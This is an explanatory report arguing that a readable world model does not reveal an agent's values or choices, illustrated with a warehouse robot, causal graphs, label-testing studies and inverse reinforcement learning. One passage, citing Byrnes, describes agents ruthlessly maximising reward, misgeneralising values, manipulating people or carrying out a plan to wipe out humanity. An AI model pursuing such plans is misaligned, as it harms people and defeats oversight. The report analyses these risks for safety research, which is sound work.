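# Whether a legible world model makes an agent's decisions legible

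## The parts of an agent that decides with a world model

A world model is the part of an AI agent that predicts what will happen next, given the current state and an action. An agent with one can compare actions by their predicted consequences before taking any. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Researchers now build world models for robots, self-driving cars and video games.

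Most world models are neural networks whose internal numbers have no labels. Others describe the world in terms closer to a person's own, such as objects, their properties, and links of cause and effect. Designers often expect this to make the agent's choices easier to understand too. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, write that a world model kept at the level of objects can make for "more focused and interpretable decision-making". A world model is legible if a person can say what each part stands for and what the model predicts if something changes. Such a model shows what the agent expects. But the parts that judge outcomes, search for plans and choose actions may stay opaque, so how far does a legible world model also show what the agent will do, and whether that is safe?

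Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, identifies a similar gap from the perspective of safety engineering. In this field, assurance means justified confidence that a system will operate acceptably safely in its intended setting. It depends on operating limits, uncertainty bounds and a notion of admissible behaviour, which Zou points out are often not part of the world model. A world model can therefore forecast an accident accurately without containing anything that marks the accident as unacceptable.

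### From prediction to action

To use its forecasts to choose an action, an agent first needs a way to score them. The reward is the number that scores an outcome or a step, so it defines what the agent is trained or told to pursue. Somebody has to design it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that a robot's reward may combine task success, execution time, energy use and safety.

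A cleaning robot gets no reward while it drives to its charger, but the drive makes all its later cleaning possible. The value function accounts for such delayed benefits by estimating how much reward will follow from a given state. This estimate is usually learned. The planner tries out action sequences in the world model and compares the results. The policy maps situations to actions. In some agents the policy is whatever the planner returns, while in others it is a trained network that acts without planning.

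For an agent that looks one step ahead, the parts fit together in a single rule:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, V(s') \,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ a candidate action and $s'$ a possible next state. The world model $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$ gives each $s'$ a probability. The reward for the step is $r(s,a,s')$, and $V(s')$ is the value function's estimate of the reward that follows $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and $\arg\max_a$ picks the action with the highest average.

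In an invented example, the cleaning robot's battery is low and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the robot keeps cleaning, it earns a reward of 5 now. The world model gives an 80% chance that the battery holds, which leads to a state of value 10, and a 20% chance that the robot ends up stranded, a state of value −20. The expected later value is 8 − 4 = 4, which the discount reduces to 3.6, so cleaning scores 8.6. Driving to the charger earns nothing now but is certain to lead to a state of value 12, so it scores 10.8, and the robot chooses it. The world model supplied only the probabilities of 80%, 20% and 100%.

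Planners usually roll the world model forward through several actions and add up the predicted rewards. Many also use the value function to estimate the rewards that would come after those actions. In model-predictive control, a standard method in robotics, the agent takes only the first planned action, then makes a new observation and plans again. Zhu explains that this constant feedback limits the harm from prediction errors.

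The rule also assumes that the agent knows $s$, but a real robot receives only camera images and sensor readings. An encoder, usually another neural network, estimates the state from these. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how this can fail. A robot approaches a partly hidden obstacle, its internal state stops tracking the obstacle's position, and the world model predicts a clear path. The planner, working as intended, selects that path, and a delay in execution leaves the robot too little time to stop.

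Papers define "world model" differently. Wang and colleagues define it so that it can predict reward and safety cost as well as the next state. Zidan and colleagues at one point count a "control model", which selects the actions, among a world model's three components. This report uses a narrower definition that separates prediction from scoring and choosing, even where one network does them all. Without that distinction, "we can read the world model" could mean either that people understand the agent's forecasts or that they also understand its goals and choices.

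### Structured models and latent states

The state can take very different forms. In one influential system, which Zidan and colleagues describe, Ha and Schmidhuber compressed each 64-by-64-pixel frame of a game into a vector of 32 numbers, called a latent state. Training determined what the numbers encode. No designer assigned them meanings, so printing them out explains very little.

Some latent states are not even trained to reconstruct what the agent sees, such as a game board or screen. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learns an internal transition model that predicts only reward, value and a good policy. This is enough for superhuman play, but Wang and colleagues warn that a state in this kind of model can contain everything the task needs and still omit a fact that matters for safety.

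A structured world model explicitly represents objects, their properties and their relations, often with a causal graph over them. One example is *SCOUT* (2026), a system for planning when objects hide one another. Its state is a list of slots, one for each object that may be present. Each slot holds seven numbers: three for the position of the object's centre, three for its size, and one for the probability that it exists. From the slots and the goal, the system derives a second description, which records which object is the target, which objects block access to it, what is visible, and roughly how the objects are arranged in space. The planner works on this second description, so a person could check why the robot might move a certain box first by looking up whether the box is listed there as a blocker.

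Structure also changes how prediction works. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes a general scheme in which the model predicts each object's next state from its current state, the states of the objects it interacts with, and the action. Predicting a drawer's next state need not involve a cup on a far shelf. If the state is one undivided vector, any number in it may affect any other, which makes the state harder to inspect and to change in only one place.

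A model that represents objects does not necessarily represent causes. A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. In Zou's driving example, a model may learn from records that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but an engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility itself gets worse. Suppose the records come mostly from night driving, when drivers are also tired. The correlation then mixes the effects of darkness and fatigue, while a causal graph would give each its own arrow to "collision". Kim makes the general point that, without further assumptions or interventions, passive observation does not determine what would happen under a different action.

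A system's labels are not enough to show that it has this kind of structure. COMET, the agent that Vakhitov and colleagues built, divides each image into object slots and gives every slot a "causality score". The slots are learned vectors with no named fields like those in *SCOUT*, so COMET's world model is divided by object but can't be read like a list of positions and sizes. Vakhitov and colleagues also caution that the scores are learned relevance weights, not independently identified causal effects. Even a well-structured state does not rank outcomes. Kim concludes that object structure still needs shaping by values, goals or reachability (which states the agent can get to) before a planner can use it.

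### Three ways to use the model

Two agents can have the same world model even if only one of them runs it when choosing an action. Wang and colleagues distinguish planning with the model, learning from imagination, and using the model to evaluate another system.

When an agent plans, its world model is part of the decision. COMET, for example, uses its world model together with several other parts each time it chooses an action. An encoder turns the camera image into slots, and the world model predicts the next slots and the reward for a candidate action. The planner is a tree search that explores possible futures. A policy network suggests which branches to try, and a value network scores the states the search reaches. COMET then derives an improved policy from how many times the search tried each action. To predict the reward, COMET adds the slot vectors into a single vector, which no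 longer keeps the objects separate, and feeds it to a small network.

Learning from imagination uses the world model during training rather than at each decision. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft purely from recorded data, without playing the game during training. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated) describes how it was trained. The world model learned from 2,500 hours of video of people playing, with their keyboard and mouse actions but no rewards. A policy first learned to imitate the players, then improved by trial and error inside the world model, using separate reward functions made for Minecraft.

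A policy of this kind can act without consulting the world model's predictions. The encoder may still supply its input, but the policy need not forecast or compare alternatives, since the reward and value function already shaped it during training. Wang and colleagues add that such a policy can retain regularities and biases from its imagined experience. Even a network trained both to predict and to act may not predict when it acts. Zhu cites Fast-WAM, a model trained jointly on future video and actions, which can produce actions without generating future frames and performs competitively with models that generate both.

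A world model used to evaluate an agent need not be part of that agent. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video model to look for dangerous behaviour in policies for a two-armed tabletop robot. The researchers generated scenes edited to include safety-relevant elements and let the policy act inside the predicted video. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot moved its gripper towards the block and touched a human hand. The predicted unsafe behaviours also occurred when the team recreated the scenarios with real props.

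*RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) scored robot policies in a similar way, using a video world model to produce the scenes and a separate vision-language model to judge progress on the task. The scores correlated with results on real robots at 0.989, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. This is strong evidence that a world model can help people compare policies. It gives them little insight into how any of those policies arrives at an action, because the policy runs without the evaluator once it is on the robot. A high correlation on one set of tasks also does not cover conditions that the simulation left out. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of such evidence depends on that coverage and on the evaluator's independence from the system under test.

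Today's strongest general agents are language models, in which these parts are not separate modules. Zhu explains that one network can learn both to predict the world and to choose actions through the same training on sequences of text. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) find that the pieces of a world model in such agents are spread across weights, prompts, tools and controller code, where people can hardly inspect or update them.

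### The warehouse robot

In a simple invented example, a warehouse robot has to deliver a box while a worker is on the warehouse floor. The robot's world model is structured and fully readable. It lists the box and the worker with their positions, and two routes with their lengths. Its causal graph has arrows from the choice of route to delivery time and to collision, and from the worker's position to collision.

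| Route | Predicted time | Predicted chance of collision with the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 seconds | 2% |
| Long | 50 seconds | 0% |

We assume that these predictions are correct and that anyone may read every entry and arrow. We have not yet specified the robot's reward, value function, planner or policy.

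## What it means for a model or a decision to be legible

The warehouse robot's world model is fully readable, but it does not contain the robot's choice of route. Whether the robot counts as legible therefore depends on what a person wants to know about it, and there are at least four things to ask about any agent:

- What does it take to be the case?
- What does it expect to happen if someone does X?
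- What will it do?
- Why will it do that rather than something else?

A reader can answer the first two questions from a legible world model. The list of positions shows what the robot believes about its surroundings, and the causal graph shows what it expects on each route. These beliefs may be false. For example, if the encoder has mistaken the worker for a pillar, the list will include a pillar.

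The other two questions concern a decision. A decision is legible if a person can predict it and trace it to the beliefs, values and search that produced it. The world model supplies only the beliefs. A person can also be able to predict a decision but not explain it, or the reverse. A worker who has watched the robot take the short route every morning for a year can predict tomorrow's route without knowing why the robot takes it. An engineer with a full log of yesterday's search might be able to explain a detour that nobody predicted.

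### Three senses of transparency

People use the word "interpretable" without distinguishing these questions. Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that machine learning papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He separated three senses in which a model can be transparent. A small causal graph shows how these senses differ. It is a standard example from Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs. The season affects how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler each make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk may be slippery.

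Lipton's strictest sense is simulatability, which means a person can hold the whole model in mind and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. If each of the five variables has only two values, the graph needs eleven probabilities, few enough to work through on paper. Suppose that in summer the sprinkler runs on 60% of days and rain falls on 10%, independently. Either one is sure to wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery half the time. The sidewalk stays dry with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so it is wet with probability 0.64 and slippery with probability 0.32. If someone shuts the sprinkler off, only rain can wet the sidewalk, and the chance that it is slippery falls to 0.05.

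Decomposability means that each input, number and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The graph has this too, since 60% is the share of summer days on which the sprinkler runs. Lipton warns against taking such explanations at face value, because they can depend on what else is in the model. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Deleting "season" from the graph causes a similar problem. Sprinkler and rain still vary together because both depend on the season, so the graph needs a link between them to fit the records. A reader could easily take that link to mean that rain switches the sprinkler off.

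The last sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the procedure that trains the model. If a person has drawn the arrows and the records are complete, training is just counting days, and everyone who counts gets the same eleven numbers. If a program must also find the arrows, the records may not determine them. A graph in which rain changes the season, and the season changes the sprinkler, fits the records exactly as well as the sensible graph, but it implies, absurdly, that making it rain would change the season.

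When a person draws its arrows, the sidewalk graph is transparent in all three senses. But Lipton was mainly discussing supervised learning, where the model's output is the answer people want, such as a diagnosis, so anyone who can simulate the model can predict that answer. An agent's world model outputs only a forecast, so a person could simulate the sidewalk graph perfectly and still not know whether an agent that uses it will turn the sprinkler on.

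Lipton also separates transparency from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a choice but may not show how the system made it. People explain themselves this way, and Lipton notes that they may decide by one process and explain by another. An agent's fluent account of its reasons could have the same weakness. It would make the decision legible only if it described the beliefs, values and search that actually led to the action.

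### Legible and predictable motion

Roboticists use "legible" in another sense. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines motion as legible if an onlooker who does not know the robot's goal can quickly infer it from the motion. The paper distinguishes this from predictable motion, which matches what an onlooker who already knows the goal would expect.

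Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a case like this to show the conflict. A straight reach is efficient, so it is what an onlooker who knows the target expects, but for much of the way it could end at either cup. An early curve away from the wrong cup is less efficient and gives the target away sooner. The paper scores the legibility of a trajectory $\xi$ as

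$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^{*}\mid \xi_{0\to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

where $P(g^{*}\mid \xi_{0\to t})$ is the probability that the onlooker gives to the true goal $g^{*}$ after watching until time $t$, $T$ is the time at which the motion ends, and the weight $f(t)$ is larger for earlier moments. To put invented numbers on it, take four moments with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the straight reach leads the onlooker to probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, it scores 0.59. A curve that leads to 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 scores 0.85.

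Predictability needs a separate measure from legibility. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures it as the average log-likelihood per step of the finished trajectory, given the actual goal and the context, and notes that exaggerated motion can raise legibility while lowering predictability. Dragan and colleagues found in experiments that the two can conflict.

Neither property requires anyone to look inside the robot. A robot's motion can make its target obvious even if its policy is entirely opaque, and a readable world model doesn't guarantee that anyone watching can guess the target. Predictability in this sense also assumes that the goal is known and that the robot will pursue it efficiently. A world model contains neither the goal nor that assumption. For someone standing next to the warehouse robot, legible motion may well be more useful than a legible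 causal graph, but it helps only once the robot has started to move, and it reveals the goal without the reasons for it.

### Do the labels do the work?

John Wentworth (2022) denies that the sidewalk graph is legible, though this section has so far treated it as an obvious example. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, he argues that people find the graph easy to understand because of words like "sprinkler" and "rain", which the mathematics doesn't use. A program that runs the graph would behave the same way with any other names.

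The idea behind the test goes back to at least 1976. *Truly Part of You* describes how Drew McDermott criticised AI programs that year for trying to represent happiness by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. He advised programmers to rename a node to something like G1073 and see whether they still admired their system. The essay adds that such a program could not recover its suggestive English names if they were deleted.

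The same treatment applies to the sidewalk graph. Wentworth suggests a second subject that the graph could describe, so the table shows both readings next to a version with arbitrary names.

| Arbitrary name | Direct causes | Sidewalk reading | Sleep reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | none | season | season |
| G2 | G1 | sprinkler | room temperature |
| G3 | G1 | rain | exercise |
| G4 | G2, G3 | wet sidewalk | sleep quality |
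| G5 | G4 | slippery sidewalk | productivity the next day |

Every calculation still gives the same result, so switching G2 off lowers the probability of G5 from 0.32 to 0.05, as before. But a reader who has only the first two columns cannot tell whether G5 is about broken hips or a slow day at the office. They can use the graph to calculate what to expect from an action, but they cannot tell what the action is.

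Wentworth anticipates and accepts the reply that connecting symbols to the world is not the job of a causal model, but argues that interpretability is about this connection. When researchers find a neuron in an image network that responds to trees and only to trees, they have learned what it stands for. To learn the same about a node called "tree", they would have to ignore the name and find out what the node responds to, and Wentworth holds that people are no better at this for nodes than for neurons. The name can also lead people to think they already know what the node stands for, a risk that an unnamed neuron avoids.

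Several readers of the essay replied that in a hand-built model, a node's meaning comes from the source engineers choose for its value, not from its name. "Season" may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. If someone renames both nodes, an engineer can still trace them back to the calendar and the sensor. This seems right, and it limits the objection, because McDermott was criticizing nodes that had only a name to give them meaning, and a node connected to a valve sensor has more than that.

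Variables in large hand-written programs also drift away from what they supposedly represent, and many ordinary bugs are of this kind. Other readers answered that such mistakes are easier to repair. If the valve sensor sticks, someone can find the line of code that reads it and add a check, whereas a learned network may have no single place where its representation of a sprinkler went wrong. But a fair comparison has to be between systems that can do the same job. Nobody can write by hand a causal model that does everything a large neural network does, so a program would have to learn most of that model too, and its nodes would have no designed meanings. Size also matters, and one reviewer of the essay thought its title was plainly wrong if the causal model has five parameters and the network has five thousand.

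The agents described earlier differ on this point. SCOUT's designers chose what the numbers in each slot mean, and anyone can check the positions with a tape measure. COMET learned what to put in its slots, so there is no designed meaning to check the contents against. SCOUT's positions still have to be estimated from what the robot sees, so the numbers can be wrong even though the designers fixed what they are supposed to mean.

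In the discussion, one reader imagined an old-fashioned tree detector that looks for green pixels. It works badly, but anyone who reads its code can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter, which is surely a kind of interpretability. The opposing answer was that it is not interpretable as a tree detector, because "tree" is the wrong interpretation. Both can be right, since the detector is legible if it is labelled "green pixels" but misleading if it is labelled "tree". A legible model needs true labels, even if they are less impressive than the designer hoped.

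### Checking a label

A label is a claim about what a node tracks, and people can test it. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) devised two tests for the short descriptions that GPT-4 had written of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. One of them, the observational test, checks whether a neuron activates on all the text that fits its description and on nothing else. In a sample of 300 neurons drawn from those with the highest-rated descriptions, a neuron activated on average on only 64% of the test phrases that fitted its description, and only half of the phrases that activated it fitted the description. One neuron described as tracking days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

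A neuron could pass that test and still play no part in what the model does. The second test therefore changes the neuron's value and measures the effect on the output. Given the words "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. The experimenter then replaces the neuron's value with the one it has when the sentence mentions 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, groups of neurons picked by their descriptions had about as much effect as groups picked at random. Groups whose activity correlated with the concept had far more effect, so the information was in the network, but the descriptions identified the wrong neurons. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) observes that the common method of setting a neuron to zero shows whether the network relies on it, but not whether its description is accurate.

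Both tests also apply to a node called "rain". An engineer would first collect examples of rainy days, from drizzle to storms, and of days that might fool the sensor, such as foggy days or days when the sprinkler sprayed it. If the sprinkler turns the node on, it should be called "water on the sensor". The engineer would then set the node by hand and see whether the forecast for the sidewalk changes as it should. This second test is much easier in a causal graph than in a neural network, because the arrows already show which other nodes use the node's value. The first test is no easier, and Wentworth's comparison holds for it.

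Experiments on some image classifiers come close to Wentworth's thought experiment. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from those scores. This is meant to show people the grounds for each prediction. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept names with random strings and, in another version, with terms from Roman law. Models of a common type still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a test with 100 classes.

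The linear models did equally well with nonsense names because two linear steps in a row amount to a single one. If $f(x)$ is the network's internal description of image $x$, these models compute the concept scores as $W_c f(x)$ and the class as $W_f W_c f(x)$, where $W_c$ and $W_f$ are tables of learned weights. The second expression reduces to $W f(x)$, so the classifier can work as if the layer of concepts were not there. When Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step into the part that computes the concept scores, irrelevant names lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Changing a name also changed what the network had to learn, because a vision-language model used the names to set the target score for each image during training. This makes the linear models' result more striking than it would be if only the names had changed.

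Accurate scores are not enough either. In one case in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) covered the parts of a bird that certain concepts describe. The scores for several of those concepts rose even though the evidence for them was hidden, and the model still identified the species correctly. A concept can also carry information unrelated to its name. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model that sorts photographs into male and female encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Someone who looked at that concept would think the model had estimated the person's age.

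Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, by the condition

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's representation of it, and $Y$ is the answer the model has to give. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The representation leaks if it is more informative about the answer than the concept itself could be. One practical check is to give a classifier only concepts that should be useless for the task. If it still does well, information has leaked. In an agent, even a field that passes the observational test may therefore influence decisions in ways its name does not suggest.

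### What people understand and what programs can analyse

Arbitrary names make the sidewalk graph useless to a reader, but a program can analyse it just as easily. It can still calculate the probability of G5, find the settings that make G5 most likely, and show that once G1 is fixed, learning G2 gives no information about G3. A model is machine-analysable if a program can work out, or put firm limits on, what it predicts across a range of situations. Being machine-analysable neither implies legibility nor follows from it.

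A linear model with anonymous inputs can be analyzed without being understood. Lipton points out that people can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on data they have not yet seen. The proof does not depend on what the inputs mean, but no one can explain each weight intuitively if the inputs have no meaning that anyone can state.

Plain English descriptions can be easy to read but imprecise, as some of those that GPT-4 wrote for neurons are. Huang, Geiger and colleagues cite "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover the ingredients of pizza, all Italian food, or both. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". A program cannot check such a description until someone decides which cases it covers. The researchers suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, may be a better medium for explanations,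 although readers would then need training to understand them.

An agent that people oversee may need both properties, for different purposes. Even if every name in the warehouse model were arbitrary, a program could prove that, within the model, G7 and G12 are never in the same place on the long route. For that proof to support a safety claim, people have to decide that a collision is unacceptable, and someone has to check that G7 tracks the worker's position, including when the worker is crouching behind a shelf.

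## Why the same world model allows opposite decisions

The warehouse robot's world model predicts 20 seconds and a 2% chance of hitting the worker on the short route, and 50 seconds and no collision on the long one. These forecasts don't settle which route the robot will take, for a reason that applies to any agent with a world model:

1. What an agent decides depends on its beliefs, its values and its search.
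2. Fixing the beliefs leaves the values and the search free to vary.
3. Whether the agent is safe depends on what it decides.
4. So reading the beliefs alone does not establish that the agent is safe.

"Beliefs" here means the world model and the agent's estimate of the current state. "Values" means the reward and the value function, and "search" means the planner.

### One world model, two routes

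Suppose the robot scores each route by

$$\text{value} = -t - w\,p$$

where $t$ is the predicted time in seconds, $p$ is the predicted probability of a collision, and $w$ is the number of seconds of delay that count as much as one certain collision. The long route always scores −50. The short route scores −20 − 0.02$w$, so the choice depends on $w$ alone.

| $w$ | Short route | Long route | Choice |
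|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −20 − 20 = −40 | −50 | short |
| 1,500 | −20 − 30 = −50 | −50 | tie |
| 2,000 | −20 − 40 = −60 | −50 | long |

The routes tie when a collision counts as much as 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes, of delay. The robot takes the short route if a collision counts for less than that, and the long route if it counts for more. The robot with $w$ = 1,000 treats a collision as being as bad as almost 17 minutes of delay, but it will still take the short route every time, and at 2% per trip it will hit the worker about once in 50 deliveries. The robot with $w$ = 2,000 will not hit the worker at all. An inspector who compares their world models will find the same positions, arrows and probabilities.

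A different search can also reverse the decision. Suppose $w$ stays at 2,000, but the planner has little time and accepts the first route it finds that takes less than a minute. If it tries the short route first, the robot takes it, even though the long route is better by the robot's values. The rules and goal of Go are explicit, so Go programs test how far search alone can keep a decision opaque.

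### Exceptions to the premises

Some agents, such as Dreamer 4, act from a trained policy without searching, so the first premise does not describe how they decide. They still strengthen the conclusion, because they may choose without using even the beliefs in their world model.

In other cases the robot's values hardly matter. If the short route also had no risk of collision, every robot that dislikes delay would take it, whatever its $w$. A reader could then predict the decision from the forecasts and the mild assumption that the robot dislikes delay. That is still an assumption about values, and it would be wrong for a robot rewarded for time spent moving, which would take the long route.

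Beliefs don't logically determine values, but a world model may still contain clues about what its agent is for. For example, whatever MuZero's model represents probably matters to its task, because nothing in its training encouraged it to learn anything else. A warehouse model that tracks the worker to the centimetre suggests that the worker's position affects the robot's score. It doesn't show whether the robot scores higher by avoiding the worker or by getting close, because a robot built to chase the worker would need the same variable.

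The most important exception concerns safety itself. If a fence separates the worker from both routes, the chance of a collision is zero on each, and no value of $w$ and no planner can produce one. Reading a correct world model is then enough. To put this more generally, write the decision as $d = S(M, V)$, where $M$ is the world model, $V$ the values and $S$ the search, and let $A$ be the set of acceptable decisions. Reading $M$ establishes safety only if

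$$S(M, V) \in A \quad \text{for every } V \text{ and } S \text{ that the reader cannot rule out.}$$

Zou pointed out that $A$ is often missing from the world model, so people must supply it. The condition holds for a machine with a few harmless options. It becomes much harder to meet as an agent gains more ways to act, because either every one must be acceptable or the reader must know enough about the values and the search to rule out the bad ones.

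Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence, made a similar point about far more capable systems in a forum discussion of *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, a post in which Johannes Mayer proposed to work out how a mind builds its model of the world. Byrnes described a failure in which the world model, planner and value function all work as designed, yet the system carries out a plan to wipe out humanity. He attributed the failure to the system coming to treat something in its world model as desirable when it should not. He then asked Mayer to suppose that the world model is a Bayes net, a graph of probabilities like the one for the sidewalk, and guessed that this has "very little" to do with alignment. For example, the format of the graph does not distinguish advising a person from manipulating one.

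Mayer answered that people who understand how a system stores its concepts could limit the depth of its search or leave it only the concepts its task requires, which might exclude human psychology. Byrnes objected that an algorithm able to figure out how an engine works can also figure out how people work. He added that nobody knows at what depth dangerous plans appear, or whether they require a deeper search than the intended plans. Removing knowledge of people might prevent manipulation, but it also leaves the agent unable to take care around them. In the warehouse example, if an engineer deletes the worker from the world model, both routes appear free of collisions, and even the robot with $w$ = 2,000 takes the short one.

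*RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, July 2026) describes two ways an agent's values can go wrong. The agent may ruthlessly maximise a reward exactly as coded, through strategies the programmer did not foresee. Or a learned component such as a value function may misgeneralise, scoring familiar situations as intended but new ones wrongly. In either case, the agent's forecasts could still be perfectly accurate and readable. These arguments concern what the design permits and do not establish how likely such a plan is.

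### What behaviour reveals about values

An observer who cannot find an agent's values in its world model might try to infer them from its behaviour, which is the aim of inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always has more than one member. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

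If the warehouse robot takes the short route, an observer who knows the formula for its values learns only that $w$ is no more than 1,500. A robot with $w$ = 0 and one with $w$ = 1,400 behave identically until the worker moves closer to the short route and the chance of a collision there rises to 5%. The two routes then tie at $w$ = 600, so the first robot still takes the short route and the second switches to the long one.

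Observing an agent in more varied conditions helps an observer infer its reward. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) covers agents with entropy regularisation, which keeps some randomness in their choices so that better actions are more likely but not certain. It proves that an observer can recover such an agent's reward, up to a constant, from its behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The observer must also know how the agent turns values into actions.

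Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that knowledge. They were writing about inferring what humans want, but the mathematics applies to any agent. Their observer knows the agent's complete policy and exactly how the environment responds to every action, so it has a perfect world model and can predict every decision. It lacks only knowledge of the agent's values.

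Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" for everything that turns a reward into a policy, including biases and mistakes. They write $\pi = p(R)$, where $\pi$ is the policy, $p$ the planner and $R$ the reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

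The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. Here are four explanations of a robot that always takes the short route in the original warehouse:

| Reward | What the planner does with it |
|---|---|
| $-t - 1{,}000\,p$ | picks the route with the highest score |
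| $t + 1{,}000\,p$ | picks the route with the lowest score |
| 0 for both routes | ignores the reward and takes the short route |
| 1 for the short route, 0 for the long one | picks the route with the highest immediate reward |

The explanation with $t + 1{,}000\,p$ describes a robot that wants delays and collisions but is so bad at planning that it always gets the fewest it can. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to choose between this explanation and its opposite. The explanations with a reward of 0, or of 1 for whatever the robot does, need little more than a copy of the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such explanations are close to the shortest possible in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue, less formally, that a sensible explanation of a human being is longer because it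 has to include how strongly each bias acts and where, so choosing the simplest explanation could mean choosing one that nobody believes.

To do better, the observer needs assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and the observer cannot derive them from observation. People seem to share many of them, which would explain why they often agree about one another's motives, but it is much less clear that the same assumptions suit a machine.

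This result limits what an observer can learn by watching the agent, but engineers can often inspect the agent directly. If the warehouse robot keeps $w$ in a settings file and its planner is a short program, an engineer can read both and see which explanation is true. The difficulty is serious when the values and the search are inside a trained network, which is one reason some proposals would have designers make the values explicit.

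### From a policy to a world model, but not back

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy encodes an accurate model of its environment. Anyone with access to the policy can extract that model, even if the agent's designers never gave it one.

The proof concerns agents that see the complete state of a finite environment and accept goals as instructions. A goal may consist of several sub-goals in order, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals. The agent can be imperfect, but an agent with failure rate $\delta$ must succeed at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth $n$.

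The method gives the agent a choice between two goals and observes which one it pursues. Take an invented door that opens on 70% of pushes. The agent may succeed either by pushing it ten times and having it open at most $r$ times, or by pushing it ten times and having it open more than $r$ times. If $r$ is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance. If $r$ is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. An optimal agent therefore switches goals when $r$ reaches 7, which shows the observer that the door opens about 70% of the time. For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate $\hat{P}$ of a true probability $P$ satisfies

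$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, this bound places the estimate within about 9 percentage points of the door's true 70%. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The extracted models still had a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

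The result depends on long goals. An agent whose goals concern only the next step has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from such an agent's policy, except that they lie between 0 and 1. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the main theorem to agents that see only part of the state.

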